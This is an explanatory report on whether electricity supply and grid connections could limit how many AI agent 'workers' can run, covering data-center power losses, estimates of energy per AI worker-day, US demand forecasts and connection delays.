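# Will electricity and grid capacity limit the large-scale use of AI workers?

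## Why does electricity matter for running AI workers?

AI workers are AI agents that do work people are paid to do. An agent is a program, built on a large language model, that can carry out a task such as repairing software or preparing accounts with little supervision. One AI worker is loosely defined as an agent, or a share of several running agents, that does the work of one person. Agents run on computer chips in data centers, and those chips draw electricity for as long as they work. If AI can do much of what people now do for a living, the supply of electricity may limit how much of that work it takes on.

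AI uses a small share of national electricity, but supply can still limit it at particular sites. A country may generate plenty of electricity over a year and still be unable to deliver a large, steady supply to one site when the owner wants it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts AI at only a few percent of US electricity use, well below air conditioning at 12%. It also reports that AI companies in a hurry to build have run short of grid connections, and that some have turned to gas turbines on their own sites.

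### From the power plant to the finished task

Transmission lines carry electricity at high voltage from a power plant to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to supply the data center. The power then passes through several more stages before a chip can use it. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss at each stage. Wiring and switchgear on the site lose 2% to 3%. Battery-backed equipment that keeps the servers running during an outage loses 2% to 4%. Power supplies in the server racks lose 4% to 6%, and regulators on the circuit boards, which bring the voltage below one volt, lose 8% to 12%. Compounded, these losses total 15% to 23% of the electricity before it reaches the processor.

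AI data centers also need power for cooling and supporting equipment. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that AI chips use about 40% of the power in a leading AI data center at full load. The estimate multiplies three overheads, based largely on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and internal links. Network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the result by 1.4. The data center therefore draws about 2.44 kilowatts for every kilowatt its AI chips use.

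In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie gives a higher share for the chips, 50% to 60% in the very large facilities that cloud companies run. Much of the gap probably comes from the cooling term. Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 is for a building at peak load. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) model an annual average of about 1.145 for facilities with AI equipment. Replacing 1.4 with 1.145 raises the chips' share to 50%. Epoch AI's figure is more useful for sizing a grid connection, which has to carry the building's peak load.

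Finally, the chips run a trained model, a process called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Ostrovsky estimates that one chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations. An agent reads longer inputs, reasons at greater length and writes more to finish a task, so it uses more energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text.

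### Power, energy and the busiest hour

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses over a period. Large power plants and data centers are usually measured in gigawatts (GW), a unit of power. One GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. National statistics use the terawatt-hour (TWh), a unit of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that draws one GW without pause uses 8.76 TWh a year.

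Converting annual electricity use back into grid capacity takes more care, because data centers reserve much more capacity than they use on average, to allow for backup and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Dividing by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 22 GW. They also estimate that data centers use around 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, so 22 GW of use corresponds to roughly 44 GW of connections. The 50% is a rough figure, since there are no good data on it. Estimates of how much power data centers need can therefore differ by a factor of two depending on whether they count average use or reserved capacity.

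Grid operators also face a gap between average and maximum demand. They must balance supply and demand continuously, and today's battery systems discharge within a few hours, so they need enough plants and lines for the busiest hour of the year. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) uses federal data to estimate demand on PJM, the grid operator for 13 states in and around the mid-Atlantic and the District of Columbia. It puts peak hourly demand at 160.6 GW and average demand at 94.5 GW, about 40% lower. In principle, that leaves room for many data centers in most hours. But a data center that runs around the clock also adds to demand in the peak hour, so someone has to build extra supply to cover it.

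Location further limits how much power is available. As Mughees and colleagues point out, a state can have surplus generation while a particular connection point has no spare capacity. The lines into the area may already be at their limit, a large enough transformer may be unavailable, or the local network may be too weak to keep its voltage steady with such a large load. Fixing any of these problems requires construction, and new connections take a long time.

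### Training and inference as loads on the grid

Training, the process that produces a model from data, has created the largest single electrical loads so far. It runs one computation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which has favored very large single sites. Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its Llama 3 405B model, and sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts before cooling, compared with San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

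Ostrovsky notes that training a leading model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate around 7 GW. Developers could split a training run among several sites linked by fiber-optic cable, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites.

A training run draws fairly steady power from hour to hour, like a big factory that never closes, but its demand can swing sharply within seconds. Mughees and colleagues report that when the chips pause together to synchronize or save their progress, a facility's power use can fall from near full to 20% or 25% and recover just as quickly. Batteries and other on-site storage can absorb part of the swing.

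A workforce of AI agents uses electricity mainly for inference, which is easier to place than training because separate copies of a model can handle separate requests at different sites. Bashir and colleagues describe today's inference sites as typically 10 to 30 megawatts each, small enough to connect to local distribution lines and to resemble a commercial or light-industrial customer. When sites are spread across many regions and time zones, the rises and falls in their demand partly cancel. AI workers could therefore use spare grid capacity in many places where there is too little for a large training run. This pattern is not yet settled. Bashir and colleagues also consider a future in which large shared datasets keep inference beside the training campuses, where it would strain the same lines, and they think a mixture is most likely.

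A drawback of inference, compared with training, is that demand depends on when people use it, rising when the workday starts and falling at night. Many requests also cannot wait. A customer on the phone with an AI agent expects an immediate answer, whereas an agent can summarize a stack of documents overnight. Bashir and colleagues make the same distinction between real-time services and batch jobs that operators can defer with little harm.

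It is unclear how much the power demand of inference rises and falls. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses 24-hour profiles that are nearly flat for both kinds of work, with average power at 98.7% of the peak for training and 92.3% for inference. Smith and colleagues assume much more variation for inference. In their model, training servers run at 80% of their computing capability over the year, but inference servers will run at only 20% in 2030 because companies must size them for the hours when most users are active. Power falls less than computing does, since an idle server still draws perhaps 20% of its rated power. Even so, their formula gives such an inference server an average draw of at most 36% of its rated power, far below the 92.3% of peak in the 24-hour profiles.

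A simulation tool generated the flat profiles, and the 20% comes from industry experts' opinion, so neither number is based on measurements of working data centers. The laboratory's previous report had assumed 40% instead of 20%. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) gives some support to the lower estimate, arguing that operators will keep average use down because service gets worse when servers are full.

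If the lower estimate is right, a lot of computing capacity that already has a grid connection sits idle for much of the day, and AI workers could use it for tasks that can wait. A scenario from Smith and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. When they raise both the use of inference servers and their idle power from 20% to 30%, US data center electricity use in 2030 rises by about 21%, without the sites needing more connection capacity.

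On balance, the evidence suggests that inference now uses more electricity than training, though sources disagree. Smith and colleagues, using an industry analyst's data, attribute about 35% of AI server power in 2024 to training, falling to about 20% by 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post, quotes the agency's 2026 report as finding that the balance "has already shifted decisively from training to inference." Bashir and colleagues write that inference is still a minority of AI's computing energy, but they give no figure.

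### How much power AI uses now, and where

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run. That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's maximum power rating, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other overhead. The estimate assumes that every chip runs at full power at the same time, so actual use is lower.

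The best figure for energy use comes from the IEA. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports its estimate that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, about a third of the 485 TWh used by all data centers and about 0.5% of the world's electricity. That is an average of just under 18 GW. This is reasonably consistent with Epoch AI's 30 GW, because there were fewer chips for most of 2025 than at the end of it, chips do not always run at their maximum rating, and the two organizations define "AI" differently.

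AI's total electricity use is small but growing quickly. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, electricity use rose that year by 50% at AI-focused data centers and by 17% at all data centers, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. In mid-2026, Ostrovsky gave only a rough figure for AI's worldwide use, "tens of gigawatts."

This load is concentrated in a few places. *Powering Data* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that the United States, China and Europe accounted for about 85% of data center electricity use in 2024, at 180, 100 and 70 TWh respectively. Data centers used 1.1% of China's electricity and a little over 4% of the United States'. The load is also concentrated within the United States. Data centers use around 25% of Virginia's electricity, according to a study by EPRI, an electricity industry research institute, cited by the American Public Power Association.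 PJM expects its largest rise in summer peak demand through 2030 to be in the zone that covers Virginia, according to CleanTechnica's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers* (2026).

Ireland is the most striking national case. Its statistics office, the CSO, found that data centers used 23% of metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015. That was only 7.66 TWh, or an average of under 0.9 GW, which would be a very small share of PJM's total load. The New Carlisle site alone would use more if its computers ran at full capacity all year.

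Concentrating data centers in one area also creates the risk that a single fault will suddenly disconnect a large load, even if the yearly electricity supply is adequate. In July 2026, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia disconnected more than 3 GW of data center load, the largest event of its kind on record according to Mughees and colleagues. Voltage rose across the region before operators restored normal conditions. A similar fault in July 2024 disconnected about 1.5 GW.

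### What it means for power to be the limit

Electricity limits the number of AI workers only if it runs out before something else does. Economists call the input that runs out first the binding constraint. Suppose a company owns one million AI chips and each needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Running them all takes 2 GW. If the company can get only 1.5 GW, it can run only 750,000 chips. Power is then the binding constraint, so buying more chips would add no work, while an extra 0.1 GW would run another 50,000 of the chips it already has. If the supply grows to 3 GW, every chip runs, 1 GW goes unused, and chips become the binding constraint. In general, the number of chips a company can run is the smaller of the number it owns and the available power divided by the power each chip needs.

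Real companies have more room to adjust than this example allows. A company short of power can replace its older chips with newer ones that do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Companies can also move chips to places that have power. A local electricity shortage therefore reduces the world's computing by less than the example suggests, provided that other sites have spare grid connections.

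Electricity and AI chips are both scarce at the moment. The IEA describes tight supplies of gas turbines, transformers and grid connections. It also describes a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last through at least the end of 2027. Price is unlikely to determine whether power or chips are the limit. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with the hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too, even at a premium. But paying more may not get it connected to the grid sooner.

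## How much electricity would a large AI workforce use?

Nobody has measured the electricity use of an AI workforce, so any figure depends on a guess about how much computing it takes to do a day of human work. A 2025 estimate based on chips implies about 2.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per worker-day, the work a person does in eight hours. A 2026 estimate based on prices gives about 20 kWh. The European Union uses about 17 kWh of electricity per person per day for all purposes, according to Our World in Data.

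### Starting from the chips

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that its models could already do. Using press reports, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. About 44% of this capacity, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, was used for inference. Chips running a model reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed, so Epoch estimated that this capacity could perform about 10 trillion trillion calculations a day. OpenAI's GPT-5 model needed perhaps 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, so OpenAI could generate 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

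An estimate from usage data was at the lower end of that range. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% more for customers who use the model through their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two methods and estimated a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate 19 trillion tokens would match 80 million people. Epoch also used results from METR, an organization that times people and AI models on the same software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would match 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate has a median of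 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Epoch did not estimate the workers' power use, so this calculation is an addition to its work. Epoch's figure of 30 GW for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 covers roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5 kW each, including overhead. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would draw 720 MW and use about 17 million kWh a day. Divided among 7 million workers, that is 2.5 kWh per worker per day, or about 100 watts around the clock, as much as one old incandescent light bulb. Epoch's interval for the number of workers gives a range of 0.06 to 43 kWh per worker per day.

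The figure of 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent is much less uncertain than the number of workers. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle site at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW, or 1.6 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Using 1.1 kilowatts instead of 1.5 would lower the electricity used per worker-day to 1.8 kWh.

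### Starting from the price

The 2026 estimate calculates electricity use from what customers pay. It assumes that a worker-day takes about 12 million tokens at $1.40 per million, or $16.80. About 60% of that covers running the model and delivering its output, and about 12% of that cost, or $1.21, goes to electricity. At $0.06 per kWh, $1.21 buys 20 kWh. A billion AI workers, each working 250 days a year, would use about 5,000 TWh, or 16% of the electricity the world generated in 2025.

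The model's author first used much higher inputs of 140 million tokens per worker-day and $5 per million tokens, which would give 840 kWh with the other inputs unchanged. A reader then pointed to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on analysts' work, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Eight hours of this work seemed to cost $7 to $30 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or very roughly 7 million to 30 million tokens. The author cut both inputs, and the estimate fell about fortyfold. The estimate is still a rough guess, since one reader's comment could change it so much, and the author presents it as an exploration.

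Price is also an indirect measure of energy use. If a company halves its prices to win customers, the model's electricity estimate halves too, even though the chips draw as much power as before.

### Why the estimates differ eightfold

Most of the gap comes from the number of tokens. Epoch's medians imply 2.7 million tokens per worker-day, and the price-based model uses 12 million, about 4.4 times as many. The rest comes from the energy per token, which is 0.9 kWh per million tokens in the calculation from Epoch's figures and 1.7 kWh in the price-based model, about 1.8 times as much.

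The two token counts probably cover different text. An agent works in many short steps, and at each step the model needs everything that came before, such as instructions, files and earlier results. Servers keep the processed text in a memory called a cache, so rereading it takes far less computing than reading it for the first time. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that the cache supplies more than 95% of the input in their benchmark of coding-agent sessions. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens against 1.4 trillion for people, and most of what the agents read was text they had already seen (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*).

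The SemiAnalysis token counts include this repeated text, whereas Epoch's estimate mainly covers tokens that GPT-5 generates. The average token in the price-based model should therefore take less energy than one in Epoch's estimate, but the model assigns it nearly twice as much. A larger AI model could explain some of the difference, but 20 kWh still looks high for the office work the estimate is based on.

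### Checking against other figures

The IEA's estimates, as reported by Our World in Data, allow a rough check. A standard request to an AI agent uses about 1.1 watt-hours of electricity at the chips, and an agentic request with reasoning uses about 50. Server overhead and cooling raise that 50 to about 120 watt-hours for the data center. At that rate, 2.5 kWh per worker-day would cover about 20 reasoning requests, and 20 kWh would cover about 165. The lower estimate is right if each request replaces about 24 minutes of human work, and the higher one is right if each replaces about three minutes. People usually give an agent more than three minutes' work when the task needs long reasoning, so this check slightly favors the lower estimate.

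In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed compared the price of AI runs on METR's tasks with the cost of renting chips, and concluded that an H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, eight hours of expert work takes 6 kWh, which is between the previous estimates.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a more recent study from Epoch AI, projects chip supply from shipments of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 through 2027. Running today's most capable models nonstop, those chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, matching the working hours of 8 billion employees.

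Li and Bye give no power figure in their summary, but one can be estimated from a benchmark of agents per megawatt. The benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), replays recorded coding sessions, adds agents until responses become too slow, and divides the number of agents by the measured power of the chips. NVIDIA reports 61,400 DeepSeek agents per megawatt on its GB300 systems at 30 tokens a second, or about 16 watts per agent. The benchmark leaves out ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Including them raises the figure to about 40 watts, so 1.9 billion agents would draw about 76 GW. If the same hardware draws the same power when it runs the most capable models, eight hours of an agent's time takes 3.6 to 18 kWh.

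That range is close to the one from the older estimates, although it measures something different. Li and Bye count the hours that agents run, and an agent may do more or less work in an hour than a person does.

### How many AI workers would 50 GW run?

In 2025 Anthropic called for 50 GW of new power for AI in the United States. The table uses this figure as a test case, assuming that all 50 GW runs inference around the clock and that each AI worker completes one worker-day every day of the year.

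| Basis of the estimate | kWh per worker-day | Average watts per AI worker | AI workers on 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's token count, with power added | 2.5 | 100 | 500 million |
| caseymilkweed's chip-hours, with power added | 6 | 250 | 200 million |
| Li and Bye's agent-hours, with power added | 3.6–18 | 150–760 | 65–330 million |
| Token prices | 20 | 840 | 60 million |

The world has roughly a billion knowledge workers, by caseymilkweed's count, so 50 GW would power enough AI workers to match between 6% and 50% of them. Matching all of them would take 100 to 840 GW. Total US electricity use averages about 470 GW.

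If AI workers worked 250 days a year, as people do, and the load were spread evenly, the same electricity would support nearly 50% more of them. If customers wanted all the work done in the same eight hours of the day, each worker would need three times the power while working, and 50 GW would support only 20 million to 160 million workers. Any electricity used for training would lower these numbers further.

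### What would change the result

Failed attempts raise the energy used per useful result. METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If an agent succeeds at that rate and the user discards the failures, each accepted result takes two attempts on average, which doubles the range to 5 to 40 kWh per worker-day. Checking the results uses additional energy.

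Harder work also tends to need more tokens. In a set of AI research tasks cited by caseymilkweed, agents used about 29 million tokens of input and half a million of output in each eight-hour run, more than twice the price-based model's average. Long inputs also slow generation, because the model has to consult the stored text for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each has 128,000. The estimate treats every request as new, so caching narrows this fortyfold gap in practice.

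Better hardware, however, reduces the energy needed for a given calculation, halving it roughly every two years at Epoch AI's rate of efficiency improvement of about 40% a year. The energy agents need for a given amount of work has recently fallen faster than that. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity. The two differ because running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Li (2026) combines these factors in a single index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

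Those figures imply that each unit of computing supports about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If computing per watt also rose by 40%, each watt would support about 2.5 times as many. The 2.5 kWh calculated from Epoch's 2025 estimate would then fall to about 1 kWh today, for work of the same difficulty on a similar model.

It is hard to know how long such gains will last, because much of the improvement comes in jumps between chip generations. On the agents-per-megawatt benchmark, GB300 systems served about 24 times as many agents as older H200 systems. NVIDIA tuned the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup, so tuning may account for part of the gap. NVIDIA reports that its next platform, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300.

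The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen faster still, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the capability, according to Epoch AI. Electricity use per task has probably fallen less. Smaller models and better software reduce both electricity use and price, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins reduce only the price.

Customers also move to better models, which usually take more computing per task. By Li and Bye's figures, the same hardware supplies 11 to 57 times as many working hours on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on the most capable models. An employer's choice between the two would affect electricity use more than several years of progress in chips would.

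### Would cheaper work mean more electricity?

Greater efficiency lowers the electricity used per task, but it also makes tasks cheaper, so people may order more of them. Economists call this a rebound. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a task and the electricity it needs both fall tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.7, the number of tasks grows about fivefold and total electricity use halves. With an elasticity of 1.2, the number of tasks grows about sixteenfold and total electricity use rises by nearly 60%.

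*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 in a long-run model of the US energy system. The model calculates electricity demand as the amount of computing multiplied by the energy per calculation. With energy per calculation held fixed, AI data centers use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity. Changing the price elasticity moved demand by no more than 5%. But the income elasticity sets how fast AI use grows as the economy grows, and its highest value raised mid-century demand by about 150%.

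The weak response to price provides little evidence about rebound, however. Kim and colleagues varied the elasticity while holding efficiency fixed, so the price of computing probably changed too little to affect demand much. They also took their elasticities from studies of internet services and other digital goods, because long-run data on AI do not exist. Their result on efficiency is more useful here. Rapid efficiency gains hold electricity demand down, but when the gains slow, growth in use pushes it up.

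In recent data, AI use is growing faster than efficiency. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the number of tokens processed, both by Google and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025 even as their chips improved. Use grew partly because prices fell and partly because models became able to do more work that people would pay for. Whatever the cause, it would be unwise to count on efficiency to reduce total electricity use over the next few years.

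### The trouble with counting in people

Every figure for AI workers depends on a conversion rate between tokens and human work, but no single rate holds across tasks. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but fails at other tasks however many tokens it uses. The 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include some tasks that GPT-5 can't do.

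The method used to count AI workers can affect the electricity estimate more than any other factor. Epoch uses human thinking speed to equate OpenAI's daily tokens to the work of 80 million people. Dividing the same computing capacity by a common estimate of the human brain's capacity gives only about 100,000 workers, so the electricity per worker-day is 800 times higher.

Real use also suggests that token counts are a poor measure of work done. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to figures cited by Epoch AI, or about 24 million per employee per day. That averages two full-time AI workers per employee by the price-based model's estimate, and nearly nine by Epoch's median. It is hard to believe that Meta got three to ten times as much done. Many of the tokens were probably reread from a cache, and some of the rest went into drafts, failed attempts and work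 that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Electricity per accepted task would be a better measure, at least for work with a clear end, such as fixing software or preparing a set of accounts, but most AI companies have not published the data needed to calculate it. Until they do, the number of AI workers that a gigawatt can support will remain uncertain. The central estimates differ by a factor of eight, and the range is much wider if Epoch's full interval is included.

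## Can the grid supply that much power in time?

The US grid can probably meet the lower forecasts of AI demand for 2030, but the higher ones would require much faster grid connections than developers get today. The forecasts range from about 50 GW to 100 GW. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, expects about 82 GW of dependable new capacity by 2030, and AI will have to share it with homes, factories and electric cars.

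### What the demand forecasts count

The call for 50 GW comes from Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025). The company expected a leading training run to need a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Training by a handful of competing American companies would take 20 to 25 GW in total, and many experts expected inference to take at least as much. Anthropic also drew on outside forecasts, including RAND's projection that AI would need 117 GW worldwide in 2028. The United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use, so keeping that share would take more than 50 GW.

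RAND made its projection in January 2025 by extending the growth in AI chip production. A RAND newsletter in the Archive of Political Emails gives the figures for 2027 and 2030. EPRI and Epoch AI modeled four scenarios for the United States, according to RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ostrovsky extended the recent trend of data centers' power needs roughly doubling every year. The IEA forecasts annual electricity use, which it expects to triple at AI-focused centers between 2025 and 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?*

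| Forecast | Region | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2025 | World | 68 GW in 2027, 327 GW in 2030 | Extends growth in chip production |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | United States | At least 50 GW by 2028 | Expected training runs and outside forecasts |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | United States | Over 50 GW by 2030 | Four scenarios |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | United States | Possibly 100 GW by the end of the decade | Extends the recent trend |
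| IEA, 2026 | World | 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW | Projects annual electricity use |

Some of these amounts are closer than they look. AI-focused data centers drew an average of about 18 GW in 2025, while all the AI chips sold by the end of that year would need 30 GW at full power. At the same ratio, the IEA's average of 53 GW corresponds to nearly 90 GW of capacity worldwide. Roughly half of that, 45 GW, would be in the United States, which is close to the forecast from EPRI and Epoch AI. The same share of RAND's figure for 2030 would be about 160 GW, far above the rest.

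The remaining gap comes from how long each forecaster expects rapid growth to last. RAND's figures rise by almost 70% a year. The IEA projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centers will triple over five years, which is growth of about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. If it kept growing at 50% a year, it would reach nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, two and a half times the IEA's figure.

So far, the older forecasts have been too low more often than too high. Anthropic cites a 2023 forecast from Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, that AI would use 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could already draw more than that. Running RAND's growth rate backward from 2027 gives about 24 GW for 2025, which is also below Epoch AI's 30 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI started from 5 GW in the United States in mid-2025, but if the country had half of the 30 GW, it would have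 15 GW by the end of the year. These comparisons somewhat overstate the build-out, since some of the chips sold were not yet running.

Growth of 50% a year would take the United States from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to Anthropic's figure of 50 GW at the end of 2028. However, single sites are behind Anthropic's schedule. The 2.3 GW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in 2028 is less than half of what Anthropic expected one training run to need, so a company would have to split such a run between sites.

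### From 300 GW of plans to 82 GW of supply

On paper, the United States has more than enough power on the way. RAND counted plans for 300 GW of new capacity by 2030, with 151 GW on the grid and 149 GW behind the meter (on users' sites). These are nameplate figures, the most each plant can produce under ideal conditions. TechRepublic reports that RAND reduced them to 82 GW of net available capacity, with 33 GW on the grid and 49 GW on users' sites.

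RAND made several deductions to reach that number. It discounted planned projects because many never get built. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that developers completed only 13% of what they proposed between 2000 and 2020. RAND also subtracted old plants that will close, because replacing a coal plant with a new gas plant of the same size adds no capacity.

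Planners also credit each plant only with the output they can expect when the grid is most likely to run short. A solar farm produces nothing on a winter evening, and even a gas plant can break down or run out of fuel. In PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, plants that could produce 202 GW at full output counted as only about 150 GW of capacity in the latest auction.

RAND assumed that data centers never reduce their use, so it counted their full demand in the hours when the grid is most strained. If they cut back in those hours, the same supply would serve more data centers. RAND also found most of the 82 GW in Texas. Texas runs its own grid, so a surplus there would do little for a data center in Virginia.

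AI also has to share the 82 GW with other growing uses. ITIF's *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy* (2025) points out that electric cars and the electrification of homes and industry are raising demand too. If US AI's power needs grew from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, the extra 35 GW would leave over half of the new supply for everyone else. If they grew to 100 GW, the extra 85 GW would exceed all of the new supply. RAND (2025) warned that AI's needs alone may exceed the grid's net capacity by 2030.

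Existing power plants could generate more electricity outside the busiest hours. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) modeled what happens if data centers grow faster than expected. In that scenario, builders could add little capacity by 2030 because gas turbines are scarce and grid connections are slow, so existing gas and coal plants would run for more hours and supply 55% to 85% of the additional electricity.

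### Why a grid connection takes years

Before a power plant can join the grid, the grid operator has to check that it won't overload the lines. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the process. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the new plant connected, works out which lines and transformers need upgrading, and gives the developer a cost estimate. If the developer goes ahead, the operator studies the physical connection and gives another estimate. They then sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades. Data centers go through a separate but similar process.

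The median power plant waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Just getting from the first request to a signed connection agreement took a median of 34 months.

The wait grew because developers make far more requests than they intend to carry out. A request costs little and holds a place in line, so a developer may apply at several sites for one project, or apply before it has any customers. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies of projects further back in line, because those studies assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for certain upgrades. After one restudy, the upgrade bill for a wind farm that was already running rose from $33.5 million to $99 million. Long waits and uncertain costs give developers another reason to apply in several places, which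 lengthens the line further.

Grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal disrupts the others less, and they charge higher deposits, but the backlog has kept growing. Texas connects plants faster than other regions, largely because it lets them start before the utility has finished the upgrades, as long as they shut down when the lines are full.

A plant that applied for a grid connection in December 2026 and waited 55 months would connect in July 2031. Most of the grid's new supply for 2030 therefore has to come from projects already in line or from faster routes, such as replacing an old plant at a site that already has a connection.

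New power lines take even longer. Anthropic reports that transmission projects finished since 2005 took more than ten years on average. It also estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes up to two years to build, so a site meant to open in 2028 needed its approvals by 2026.

### Equipment shortages and local opposition

A project with all its approvals may still lack equipment. In 2025, Anthropic put the wait for American-made transformers and circuit breakers at about three years. Imports can be faster, but a sudden halt in trade could cut them off. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) treats weak supply chains for electrical equipment as a threat to meeting AI demand by 2030. A company that generates its own electricity avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it still has to buy turbines, transformers and switchgear.

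Local opposition is a growing obstacle. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B, a news organization, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

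These votes are unlikely to stop the national build-out, since a developer can look for a town that is more willing. But moving usually means getting new permits and a new place in the line for a grid connection. Local zoning can also stop power plants. Anthropic cites a survey of wind and solar developers in which it was among the most common reasons that projects failed.

### Warnings from regulators and PJM

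Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) expects summer peak demand to rise 24% over the next ten years, mostly because of data centers. The forecast comes from NERC's January 2026 long-term assessment. In May, NERC issued its highest level of alert because some data centers had disconnected from the grid without warning or changed their demand very quickly. The alert requires grid companies to study and control such loads more closely, which will make connecting new ones more work.

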